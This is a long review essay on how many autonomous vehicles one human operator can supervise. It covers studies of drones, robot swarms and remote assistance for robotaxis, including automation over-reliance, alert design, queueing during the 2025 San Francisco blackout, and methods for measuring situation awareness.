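Chen and colleagues cite work by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people over-relied on automation when they had several tasks but not when they had only one. Some of this reliance is sensible for the operator of a fleet, since the time saved by not checking one vehicle can go to another. It causes problems when the automation is wrong about the unchecked vehicle, and the better the automation's record, the less the operator expects an error. Very accurate aids seem to produce more over-reliance when they fail.

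The four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell provides similar evidence. Operators destroyed more targets by mistake when the software fired automatically unless they vetoed it than when they used less automated versions. Chen and colleagues report that these operators were the best at perceiving and understanding the current situation, but not at projecting what would happen next. Only three people used each version, so the evidence is suggestive at most, but this is the pattern to expect if operators understand the situation and mispredict the automation.

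### False alarms and misses

Alerts shape an operator's beliefs in two ways. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance is the assumption that all is well when none sounds. Joachim Meyer hypothesized that the two are independent. False alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn that alerts can wait, and misses should reduce reliance, because people learn to keep checking.

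Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. Most designers choose high sensitivity to guard against misses, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007). The more drones an operator supervises, the more often false alarms occur. Suppose each drone develops a real fault once in ten hours, and its detector catches every fault but also raises one false alarm an hour. Ten alerts in eleven are then false, however many drones there are. But an operator with one drone gets an alert about once an hour, while an operator with 12 gets one about every four and a half minutes. Each false alarm gives the operator another reason to think alerts don't matter.

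Levinthal and Wickens (2006) tested Meyer's hypothesis with people who controlled two or four simulated drones and looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. Chen and colleagues report that the study used three aids, one 90 per cent reliable and two 60 per cent reliable. One of the less reliable aids made three false alarms for every miss, and the other made three misses for every false alarm.

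As predicted, people with the aid prone to false alarms complied less and relied more, while those with the aid prone to misses did the opposite. The false alarms also slowed people's responses compared with both the miss-prone aid and the 90 per cent reliable one, and Levinthal and Wickens concluded that false alarms did more harm overall.

Other experiments have cast doubt on whether the two effects are independent. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, probably because people lost trust in the whole system, while misses affected only reliance. The 60 per cent aids are also a poor guide to current equipment. Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier studies and found that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than none, so a sensible company would not use one. The 90 per cent condition is closer to what an operator might have today, but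 a good modern detector should fail even less often, which makes over-reliance the bigger worry.

Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, who co-wrote the Army review, later tested a software agent called RoboLeader, which recommended route changes to people managing a team of simulated ground robots. In their experiments, published in 2012, missions took less time when the agent was always right. In a second experiment, it was 60 or 90 per cent reliable and prone either to false alarms or to misses. The type of error affected how well people edited routes, and also how well they detected targets and kept track of the situation, which the agent wasn't doing for them. All three tasks involve visual scanning.

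Operators also differ in whether an aid's false alarms or its misses harm their performance more. Chen and colleagues report an experiment by Chen and Terrence that compared people by how well they thought they could control their attention. Those who rated themselves high did worse when the aid gave false alarms, because they stopped using it. Those who rated themselves low did worse when the aid missed events, because they assumed nothing was wrong when it gave no alert. If these findings hold, no single alert setting will suit every operator on a shift.

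An alert can be correct even if it needs no action, such as a report of rising wind that then drops before it affects the drone. Lees and Lee found that alerts of this kind increased people's trust and their compliance with later alerts. An operator who can see why an alert sounded learns something true about the system, but seems likely to dismiss an unexplained alert as noise.

A vehicle also can't alert its operator to errors it doesn't recognise. Chadwick gave people one, two or four ground robots. Some of the robots occasionally did the wrong thing for their surroundings, such as following a poor route, while working exactly as designed. Operators had to notice these errors unaided, and the limits of their attention showed most in this task. An operator who believes that a robot in trouble will always call for help has a wrong model of it.

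A remote operator who sees a driverless car stop has to predict whether it will start again by itself. In a newer experiment, reported in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell tested an interface that showed how likely each car was to need help and timed how long it had been stationary. A visual alert ten seconds after a car stopped reduced unnecessary interventions. A reasonable explanation is that the alert gave operators a rule for how long to wait, which they would otherwise have had to learn by watching many cars stop.

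### When the planner keeps proposing changes

An operator also has to predict what a planner will do, and some planners change the plan every few seconds. Researchers at MIT studied this with a simulated team of air, land and sea vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones.

In the system described in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011), the operator approved a list of tasks but did not assign them to vehicles. Each vehicle bid on a task based on how much it would add to the value of that vehicle's own plan, and the highest bidder took the task. Vehicles could also swap tasks without approval, and refuel early if that let them do more later.

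Operators can easily misread this arrangement. An operator who expects vehicle 2 to search a harbour may see vehicle 3 go there instead, and a vehicle flying to base with plenty of fuel may look faulty when it is saving time. An operator could also overestimate the planner by assuming that it would plan around a doubtful sensor, when it made no allowance for uncertainty about the vehicles' own health.

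Human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50 per cent, but did not significantly help with tasks that needed fast, exact calculation. Operators are therefore sometimes right to disagree with such a planner, and they need to know which kinds of decision the planner makes badly.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, varied how often the system prompted operators to consider a new plan. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, a button lit up green and a sound played if the planner had found a plan it rated better than the current one. More frequent prompts raised workload and lowered performance. About 35 per cent of participants found the planner frustrating, and at least a third ignored the timing of the prompts.

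Operators who followed the prompts performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them and asked for new plans more often on their own. Ignoring the planner may not have caused the worse performance, because the operators chose whether to do so. People with video game experience cooperated with the planner more, and they may have been better at the task anyway.

In a follow-up study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let operators set the pace of the prompts. Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 31 each did three 15-minute missions. The prompts started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds apart, and operators could use a dial to choose any interval from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

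The starting interval influenced the interval operators chose, which averaged 65 seconds in missions that started at 30, 70 in those that started at 45, and 102 in those that started at 120. The starting interval also seemed to affect results. Operators found the fewest targets when the prompts started at 30 seconds, and destroyed the most hostile ones when they started at 45. Workload did not differ significantly between the three starting intervals, although it had when operators couldn't adjust the interval.

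Clare and colleagues take this as confirmation that rapid prompting lowers performance, but their other results make the explanation less clear. On average, operators opened new plans about equally often whatever the starting interval, and the intervals they chose did not correlate with performance. Too much replanning therefore can't easily explain the worse results at 30 seconds. The extra prompts may have distracted operators even when ignored, or the three missions, which differed, may not have been equally hard. Either way, 45 seconds is not a general rule for how often a planner should interrupt operators.

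Neither experiment directly measured what operators believed about the planner, but Chen and colleagues describe a US Navy programme on intelligent autonomy that offers some evidence. Operators there questioned automated plans and had trouble understanding the reasons for them. They also struggled to state their goals and constraints in the form the planner required, which is another possible cause of unexpected plans. A planner could now produce proposals far faster than those in these studies, but that would not help an operator who can't tell why the new plan is better. Displays that show the planner's reasons are one possible remedy.

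### Mixed fleets and changing software

Learning one planner and one type of drone is already hard, and many proposed fleets would mix several types of vehicle that can respond differently to the same command. When told to hold, a quadcopter hovers, a fixed-wing aircraft circles, and a boat without an anchor may drift with the current. An operator who expects all three to stay in place will be wrong about the fixed-wing aircraft and may be wrong about the boat.

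Experiments have generally left out this difficulty. *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2014) points out that studies of one person controlling several vehicles had generally used only one type. Estimates of how many vehicles a person can handle may therefore be too high for mixed fleets.

One result suggests that people simplify a mixed fleet by neglecting part of it. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, people looked for targets with a drone, a partly autonomous ground robot and a remotely driven one. When they had all three, they tended to rely on the drone and ignore the partly autonomous robot, although the two were equally effective. In other Army-sponsored research, people preferred drones even when they did better with ground robots. The view from above may be more appealing, so the neglect isn't clear evidence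 that people find it hard to maintain two mental models. But an operator who rarely uses a vehicle gets little practice in predicting what it will do.

Software updates can turn a fleet of identical vehicles into a mixed one. If a company updates drones A and B on Monday and C and D on Thursday, then for three days the two pairs may respond differently to the same command, though they look identical. An update can change a vehicle's behaviour substantially without changing its appearance, as when Waymo's August 2025 release led some cars to drive past stopped school buses.

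Experience protects operators less against errors caused by an update than against most other errors, because experienced operators have the strongest expectations about how the old version behaved. An update changes the machine's model but not the user's, so repeating Degani and Heymann's comparison of the two before each release would show which of the operators' expectations had become false. This would take little extra work if the company already had both models.

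### Commands that come too early

Fan-out calculations assume that a vehicle performs worse the longer the operator leaves it alone. A swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate by following simple rules, often by responding to their neighbours. Because a command takes time to work through the group, a swarm's performance can instead improve for a while when the operator leaves it alone. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for cases in which the operator may need to let the swarm settle before giving it another command.

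A simplified example shows how waiting can help. Suppose that a swarm moves at a speed proportional to its distance from its goal, so that it slows down as it gets closer. If it starts at position x₀ and heads for goal g, its position after t seconds is

x(t) = g + (x₀ − g)e^(−t/20)

The swarm starts at 0 metres with orders to go to 200. The operator then decides it should stop at 100 instead and has to choose when to send the correction.

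| Correction sent after | Swarm's position at that moment | Total time to get within 1 m of the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | 92 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 79 m | 71 seconds |
| 14 seconds | 101 m | 14 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 126 m | 85 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 173 m | 126 seconds |

The swarm takes more than six times as long to reach the new goal if the operator corrects it immediately than if the operator waits 14 seconds. This is because the swarm moves fast toward the old goal, which is distant, and passes the new one on the way. With an ordinary drone flying at constant speed, an immediate correction would cause no delay, so an operator who has learned to fix errors at once would have the wrong habit for supervising the swarm.

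The example also shows why delays in the radio link matter. If the operator sends the correction at 14 seconds and it takes two seconds to arrive, the swarm has overshot by 10 metres and the total time rises to 62 seconds. The effect would be less extreme if the operator only needed to get the swarm within about 10 metres.

In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence and proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems. They also produced an algorithm for calculating the best time to give a command, because people have a limited ability to estimate it.

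Experiments with people are more encouraging. Walker and colleagues had people guide a simulated swarm in search of targets. Communication delays made this harder, but a display that predicted the swarm's movement removed the effect of the delays. They also found evidence of neglect benevolence, which operators used to their advantage through two strategies that worked equally well. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues then had people change a swarm from one shape to another and compared their timing with the calculated best (*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, 2015). People learned to get close to the best timing, and did better when the display showed the quantities on which the robots were converging.

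Each of the four delivery drones gets its own route from a central planner, so they are not a swarm. But a fleet controller that adjusts all four routes after every change could produce a milder version of the problem. If the operator reroutes B, sees C slow down, and immediately reroutes C too, the second command may undo an adjustment the fleet controller was still making in response to the first.

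## How many vehicles can one person supervise safely?

Published estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to more than 100. Much of the difference comes from the tasks studied, since watching for a warning light takes less attention than deciding what each vehicle should do next. Researchers also count different things as failure, such as a missed event, a late response or a high workload rating, and few count unsafe commands.

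### Four to five, or twelve

Two figures appear often in this literature: four to five vehicles for an operator who controls them fairly closely, and about 12 for one in a more supervisory role. Porat and colleagues trace the lower figure to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), which pooled earlier studies of drones and ground robots. They trace the higher one to *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), which used a simulation where people redirected missiles already in flight. A missile doesn't need a landing site or enough charge to get home, so its operator has fewer beliefs to keep up to date than someone supervising delivery drones.

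Porat and colleagues also connect the gap to whether the automation needs the operator's approval before it acts. It needs approval under management by consent, whereas under management by exception it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. In the studies they cite, operators managed four to five vehicles by consent and eight to 12 by exception.

These figures don't show that people supervise 12 drones as well as they supervise five. The operator of five has to take the time to approve every plan, while the operator of 12 can only veto plans, so the drones will carry out a dangerous plan if the operator overlooks it.

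Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones with software that made recommendations. The recommendations were always right for some participants and right 95 per cent of the time for the others. The researchers recorded how many of the wrong recommendations people caught, along with mission efficiency and ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust. Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. Cummings and Mitchell's operators likewise destroyed more targets by mistake when they could only veto an attack. Management by exception, the arrangement behind the largest fleet sizes, has therefore performed poorly even with four drones.

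### Fifteen drones to watch, three to direct

Porat and colleagues' studies show how much the limit depends on the job. When faults were marked on the screen, five military operators monitored the health of ten drones as well as they had monitored five drones. The researchers then kept adding drones, and at the 17th the operators reported a high workload and a feeling of losing control.

In the next version, each drone had a single health icon on the map, and an alert appeared if it left its route. The alert cut the time operators took to notice a route deviation from three minutes to five seconds, and they managed 15 to 17 drones. But going through one drone's data still took about two minutes, so checking all 15 would have taken half an hour. The operators must have relied on the icons and alerts to decide which drones to check. The figure of 15 therefore depends at least as much on the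 fault-detection software as on the people.

The researchers then added graphs of each reading over time. Operators had previously needed 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault, and now they nearly always found it in under five. However, they could manage only ten drones, because they spent more of their time investigating faults, which took much more attention than noticing them.

Directing the drones' missions was harder still. Ten experienced operators each had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended, although the researchers had made sure no two events happened at once.

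Operators did better when they had extra tools, such as a command that made one drone follow another, and all the drones watched the same building. A single operator with three drones missed 3 per cent of the vehicles entering or leaving, compared with 1 per cent for a team of three. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for the single operator. Single operators felt lost with four drones, and some stopped looking at one of them.

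Porat and colleagues conclude that one person can monitor the health of up to 15 drones but direct no more than three. For everyday use, they recommend two drones per operator, or three when necessary, and monitoring up to six if the drones cover related areas. These recommendations are probably more useful than the maximums because they leave the operator some attention for problems.

Operators with too many vehicles may also stop using some of them, so the size of the fleet can overstate how many they are supervising. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo gave people six simulated robots for finding bombs and counted how many they controlled. People working alone used about 3.5 robots at a time and found 5 bombs each, while people working in pairs used about 2.2 robots each and found 3.6 bombs each. The difference in bombs found was not statistically significant, but with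 only eight people working alone and eight pairs, this is weak evidence that people in pairs did as well as people alone.

In a harder task with 14 robots, people working in pairs also answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental effort. That spare attention would be useful in an emergency, but a company that judged operators only by vehicles per person would see it as waste.

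### One, three and five aircraft

*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment in which fifteen active-duty drone pilots each flew with one, three and five aircraft. Testing the same pilots with each fleet size is better than comparing different groups, because differences in skill largely cancel out.

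In each 40-minute simulation, pilots sent large drones to circle points on a map for four or five minutes at a time and had to keep the drones away from other aircraft. A warning system sounded an alert before a conflict and showed which headings and altitudes to avoid. Each simulation contained six planned conflicts.

| Average result, except for the first row | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
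|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that ended in a loss of safe separation | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Extra time spent circling after a task was complete | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time before a pilot sent an aircraft back to its route | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Tasks completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Pilots with five aircraft responded to a single conflict almost as quickly as pilots with one, because an alert signaled that an aircraft needed attention and the display showed which one. They were much slower when nothing prompted them. No alert marked the end of a circling task or a conflict, so pilots had to remember to check, and with five aircraft they often checked late.

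Pilots were also slower when two aircraft had conflicts at once. They usually dealt first with the aircraft already selected on the map, in about 17 seconds. The other aircraft waited about 30 seconds, twice as long as when an unselected aircraft had the only conflict. The display used yellow for conflicts 25 to 55 seconds away and red for anything closer, so a 30-second delay could use up the whole yellow period. Some pilots did not notice the second conflict until it turned red.

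Monk and colleagues conclude that the warning system worked remarkably well with several aircraft. The response times support this, but three losses of separation are too few to compare the fleet sizes. Pilots with one aircraft had no losses in 86 conflicts, but their true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which is higher than the rate observed with five.

Only one of the three losses resulted from a slow response. In the other two, the pilot avoided the conflict and then turned back towards the route too soon. In STPA's terms, each turn back was an unsafe command given too early. The pilots may have wrongly believed the danger had passed, or they may have knowingly taken a risk to save time. Monk and colleagues say the pilots were trying to stay close to their planned paths, which fits both explanations.

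Five aircraft completed more tasks in total than three, but fewer per aircraft (2.5 compared with 3.1). The pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage.

### One hundred robots

The largest fleet in these studies belonged to a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes. They describe how, in November 2021, two trained "swarm commanders" took shifts directing a mixed group of ground and aerial robots at an army training site built to resemble a town. The commanders assigned tactics to groups of robots instead of steering each one.

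Software continuously estimated each commander's workload by combining five components, including cognitive, auditory and physical workload. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, each period of overload lasted only a few minutes. The commanders still completed their missions, often in difficult conditions.

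This is strong evidence that one person can direct 100 robots outdoors, which is much harder than in a simulator, but it isn't evidence that one person can hold an accurate picture of all of them. A commander who orders a group to search a building doesn't need to know where each robot is, and the search can succeed even if several get stuck. A delivery company can't overlook individual drones like this, because each one carries somebody's meal and could hit something.

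The periods of overload would also matter more in work that requires faster responses. A few minutes of inattention may do little harm to a building search, but NASA's pilots had less than a minute to resolve a conflict between two aircraft.

### Sudden changes in fleet size

Most experimenters keep the number of vehicles constant during a trial, but a real fleet can shrink when drones fail or grow when a colleague hands some over. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the operator. They showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

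In the first study, with 16 people, the swarm ranged from 4 to 20 drones and changed by at most two between clips. These changes had little effect on accuracy. But people tended to rate a given swarm size as more work after watching a slightly larger swarm, and as less work after a slightly smaller one. Hunt and colleagues suggest that strain from the larger swarm lingered, while the smaller swarm eased people into the increase.

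The second study, with 18 people, used swarms of eight to 24 drones and changes of up to 16 drones. Compared with an unchanged swarm of the same size, accuracy was lower when eight or more drones joined at once and higher when eight or more left. The differences in workload ratings disappeared, which Hunt and colleagues attribute to a mental reset after a shock.

That explanation is doubtful. The researchers had predicted that larger changes in swarm size would move workload ratings further from the level for an unchanged swarm, but the ratings moved closer to it. People may have based each rating on their last one, in which case the ratings reflect how people use a scale rather than how tired they are. Someone who has just rated the workload with 12 drones a 5 might also give ten drones a 5, but would be unlikely to repeat a rating after a drop from 24 drones to eight.

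The drop in accuracy is more relevant to safety. It suggests that an operator who receives eight drones at once from a colleague may track them less accurately than one who has had eight all along. But real operators would have more than seven seconds to adjust, and they would also have to give commands, which nobody did in these studies.

### Several cars asking at once

Remote assistants for driverless cars face a different problem, because several cars may need help at once. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people with no experience of remote control guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and the participant had two minutes to deal with them all. Participants used three methods: choosing from paths the car suggested, placing points on the road, or drawing a path with the mouse.

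With more requests, people missed more of them, left cars waiting longer and reported a higher workload. Cars waited least when people chose from suggested paths and longest when they drew their own. With four requests, drawing paths also led to many more misses than the other methods.

Colley and colleagues also measured how far the cars strayed from the middle of a lane, which gives some indication of the quality of the instructions. One measure, the total across all cars, rose from 168 with one car to 686 with four, but the figure per request barely changed, from 168 to 171. A second measure, averaged across cars, rose by 25 per cent. People's instructions therefore got somewhat worse, but the longer waits and missed requests were the bigger problem.

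These participants dealt only with cars that had already sent a request for help. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and assisted in five events. They complained that they lacked information, such as a view all around the truck and some sign of when it could drive itself again.

The experiments measured quite different things:

| Study | Most vehicles at once | Wrong commands | Slow or missed responses | Workload |
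|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper | 4 | Indirectly, as wrong recommendations that people failed to catch | Mission efficiency | Ratings |
| Porat and colleagues | 20 for health, 4 for missions | No | Yes | Operators' comments |
| Whetten and colleagues | 14 | Not reported separately | Bombs and mines found | Ratings and a second task |
| Monk and colleagues | 5 | Only those that led to a loss of separation | Yes | Pilots' comments |
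| Adams and colleagues | 100 | Not a main measure | Mission completion | Continuous estimate |
| Hunt and colleagues | 24 | No commands to give | Accuracy in spotting a change | Ratings |
| Colley and colleagues | 4 | Indirectly, as distance from the middle of a lane | Yes | Ratings |

A workload rating can't replace the missing counts of wrong commands, because an operator who doesn't know that drone C has stopped may feel calm while approving a route through it. Response times are more relevant, since the situation can change during a delay, but a prompt answer can also be wrong. NASA's pilots received messages that tested their situation awareness, but Monk and colleagues don't report how accurate the answers were.

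### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

In February 2026, the commercial robotaxi service Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. That is far above the limits in these experiments, but the agents aren't supervising the cars in the same sense, because they only answer requests and don't watch any car continuously.

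Even as a staffing figure, 43 cars per agent is rough. Some of the 3,000 cars are charging or under repair at any moment. The 70 agents include a special team that deals with collisions and the police, and the others can handle only the types of request they are certified for. Waymo told Markey in its letter that it plans staffing by city and time of day, so the ratio also varies. Waymo treats its detailed ratios as confidential.

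What matters for an agent's workload is how often requests arrive and how long each takes. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 2,400 an hour. Suppose that each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time:

| Requests that reach an agent | Agents busy on average |
|---|---|
| One for every ten rides | 2 |
| One for every ride | 20 |
| Five for every ride | 100 |

Seventy agents on duty would be mostly idle in the first case and badly overstretched in the last. Waymo doesn't publish the number of requests, but it says its cars resolve most of their questions before an agent answers, which suggests that the load on an ordinary day is well below the maximum.

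A small pool of operators can supervise a large fleet because cars don't usually need help at the same time. While one car waits behind a delivery van, hundreds of others are driving normally, and requests from the fleet arrive at a fairly steady rate. But when one event affects many cars, their requests arrive together.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the blackout caused a spike in these requests. The requests backed up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams.

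Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

At an NHTSA forum, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas said that the extra check had been counterproductive in this case. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* quotes Drutchas as saying the company had learned that a car should sometimes "trust its opinion and proceed" without an answer. Waymo is also giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

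Waymo's explanation is plausible, but it leaves out how many requests the cars made, how long they waited and how many got stuck. The 7,000 figure counts only successful crossings, so it can't show how often the system failed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests other possible causes, which he labels as speculation: the power cut might have disrupted the wireless links, or the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. Axios reports that mobile networks went down. Waymo's account of a backlog doesn't rule out either problem.

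Smith also suggests that companies may have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the agents can handle. The order in which agents answered mattered because some robotaxis were blocking others, and helping a car at the back of a jam achieves nothing until the car at the front moves. To choose the right order, someone has to know what is happening along the whole street, and agents answering separate requests don't.

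### Why averages mislead

The total amount of work in San Francisco may have been quite small. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required an agent for 30 seconds, they would have taken about 58 hours of agents' time, enough to keep ten agents busy if spread evenly over six hours. But this average makes the staffing look ample because it ignores how many cars requested help at the same time.

A simplified example shows how a queue can form. Suppose 300 cars are driving in a blacked-out area, and 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Each car reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and does not cross until an agent answers. If an agent were always free, each car would request help once every 150 seconds and occupy an agent for 30 of them, a fifth of the time. The 300 cars would therefore need 60 agents.

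With only 20, the agents are never idle, and a queue grows until the waiting cars slow the flow of new questions. If there are N cars and c agents, each answer takes S seconds and each car drives for D seconds between questions, then the wait in the queue is

W = N × S/c − S − D

which here is 300 × 30/20 − 30 − 120, or 300 seconds. Each car drives for two minutes and then stands at a junction for five and a half, including the time the agent takes to answer.

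| Change | Agents needed to keep up | Wait in the queue with the agents available |
|---|---|---|
| None: 20 agents, a question at every signal | 60 | 5 minutes |
| 30 agents instead of 20 | 60 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 agents, a question at one signal in five | 14 | Usually little or none |

Increasing the number of agents by half still leaves a long wait, but having the cars request help less often almost eliminates it. This supports Waymo's decision to let cars proceed without an answer. The example understates the problem, because a real car waiting at a junction blocks other cars and gives them new reasons to request help.

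When cars ask for help less often, agents have fewer chances to catch the cars' mistakes. That risk is probably acceptable at a dark traffic signal, where the rule is simple and the car can see other traffic. It would be much harder to justify beside a stopped school bus, where a child may be out of sight, so a rule that lets cars proceed whenever agents are busy would be too broad.

An operator with a small, fixed fleet can face the same problem. In the NASA experiment, a second simultaneous conflict doubled the response time for one aircraft, even though two conflicts in 40 minutes would hardly affect a pilot's average workload. An operator who can comfortably handle nine drones when problems arise one at a time may be unable to reroute four within a few minutes of an airspace closure, particularly if each new route affects the others.

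Experimenters influence the result when they decide whether problems can coincide. Porat and colleagues kept events apart, Monk and colleagues included one double conflict in each simulation with several aircraft, and Colley and colleagues had every request arrive together. A limit from a trial with well-spaced problems shows how many vehicles an operator can supervise when problems come one at a time.

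Companies can also reduce the number of vehicles when their staff are busy. In its letter to Markey, Zoox says it monitors its agents' workload in real time and can bring in more agents, transfer requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. This should work when demand rises gradually over an evening. It helps less in a sudden blackout, because the cars already on the road still have to cross junctions without working traffic lights to return to their depots.

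## How is a wrong picture measured, and is it a cause of error or a label for it?

Response times and workload ratings may not reveal that an operator has a wrong belief. To find out what the operator believes about a particular drone, a researcher can ask questions, track the operator's eyes or infer the belief from the operator's commands. Military testers often have to show that a new system maintains or improves situation awareness, but Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) point out in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that testers have no single standard way to measure it.

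Accident investigators often write that an operator "lost situation awareness", and critics reply that this only restates that something went wrong. To show that a wrong picture caused the error, a researcher needs to measure what the operator believed using evidence other than the error itself.

### Asking factual questions

The best-known test of what operators know is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The researcher pauses a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as which drones are moving or which will have to land next. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's records. In the example of drones B and C, a pause 25 seconds after the proposal, five seconds before the operator approved the plan, would have revealed that the operator thought C had already passed the crossing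 point.

But a pause can detect a wrong belief only while the operator holds it. The operator was wrong about C for 80 seconds before the drones met, so three pauses at random moments in a half-hour session would have only about a 13 per cent chance of detecting that belief.

An average score can also hide a wrong picture. Suppose the researcher asks five questions about each of the four drones, and the operator gets only C's movement wrong. The operator scores 95 per cent but is about to send B into C's path. The operator also has to answer from memory, so a person who remembers little but knows where to look may score badly.

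Researchers can't blank the screens while real drones are in the air, but they can ask questions while the operator keeps working with the displays visible. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, they record how long each answer takes as well as whether it is correct, because an operator who needs ten seconds to say whether vehicle C is moving probably didn't already know. But the questions add work, and one about C may prompt the operator to check the map and correct the belief the researcher wanted to study.

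### Asking operators to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on the operator's own opinion. After a session, operators rate the demands on their attention (D), the attention they could supply (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is

SART = U − (D − S)

In the short version, each rating runs from 1 to 7, so the score can be anything from −5 to 13. Two operators looking at the same map might give these ratings:

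| Operator | U | D | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes that C has gone, and is about to approve B's plan | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Has seen C stop, and is working out what to do about B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The operator with the false picture gets twice the score of the one who noticed the problem. The formula does not compare the operator's beliefs with the drones' true positions, so a confident operator can be wrong and still score highly. Noticing a problem can lower the score, because it makes the situation more demanding.

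The formula also makes the score depend on workload. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), people assisting automated vehicles had much lower SART scores when they had to do a second task. They may have known less about the vehicles or just felt busier, since a higher demand rating alone lowers the score.

A more recent experiment by Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, has the same weakness. Eighteen people monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. They had camera views, a vest that vibrated to signal where each hazard was, or both. They monitored one vehicle at a time and gave no commands.

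With camera views alone, the average SART score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, on a scale with more items than the short version. Workload ratings were higher for the drone. Wang and colleagues conclude that people are less aware when supervising aircraft, but the tasks also differed in where hazards could come from, with 14 positions at three heights around the drone and eight positions on one level around the car.

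The vest results show that self-ratings can miss gaps in a person's awareness. People who had only the vest, with the screens switched off, rated their awareness higher than people who had only the cameras. They probably felt well informed because the vest indicated where the hazards were, but they could see nothing else around the vehicle. Participants also reported aloud the number, location and order of the hazards. Wang and colleagues could have scored those answers against the simulation, but used only ratings as outcome measures.

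They also cite earlier research that gives reason for caution about SART. In a 1998 comparison by Endsley and others, SAGAT reflected how much operators knew, while SART was more closely related to their confidence. In a later study of control-room operators, ratings of demand and supply grouped with ratings of workload, and only ratings of understanding were separate.

### Watching where operators look

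Eye tracking avoids interrupting operators or relying on their opinions. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested five military helicopter pilots in a simulator. The pilots assigned tasks to drones on a map, starting with one drone and ending with seven. Occasionally, a text message told them to look at a particular drone. The researchers measured the time between a pilot's eyes leaving the message and settling on the right drone, assuming that a pilot who knew where it was would look straight at it.

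The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. None of the differences was statistically significant. Shillig and colleagues still conclude that pilots can keep track of far fewer drones than the five to seven they had expected. Five pilots are too few to support that conclusion, especially since the times do not rise steadily with the number of drones.

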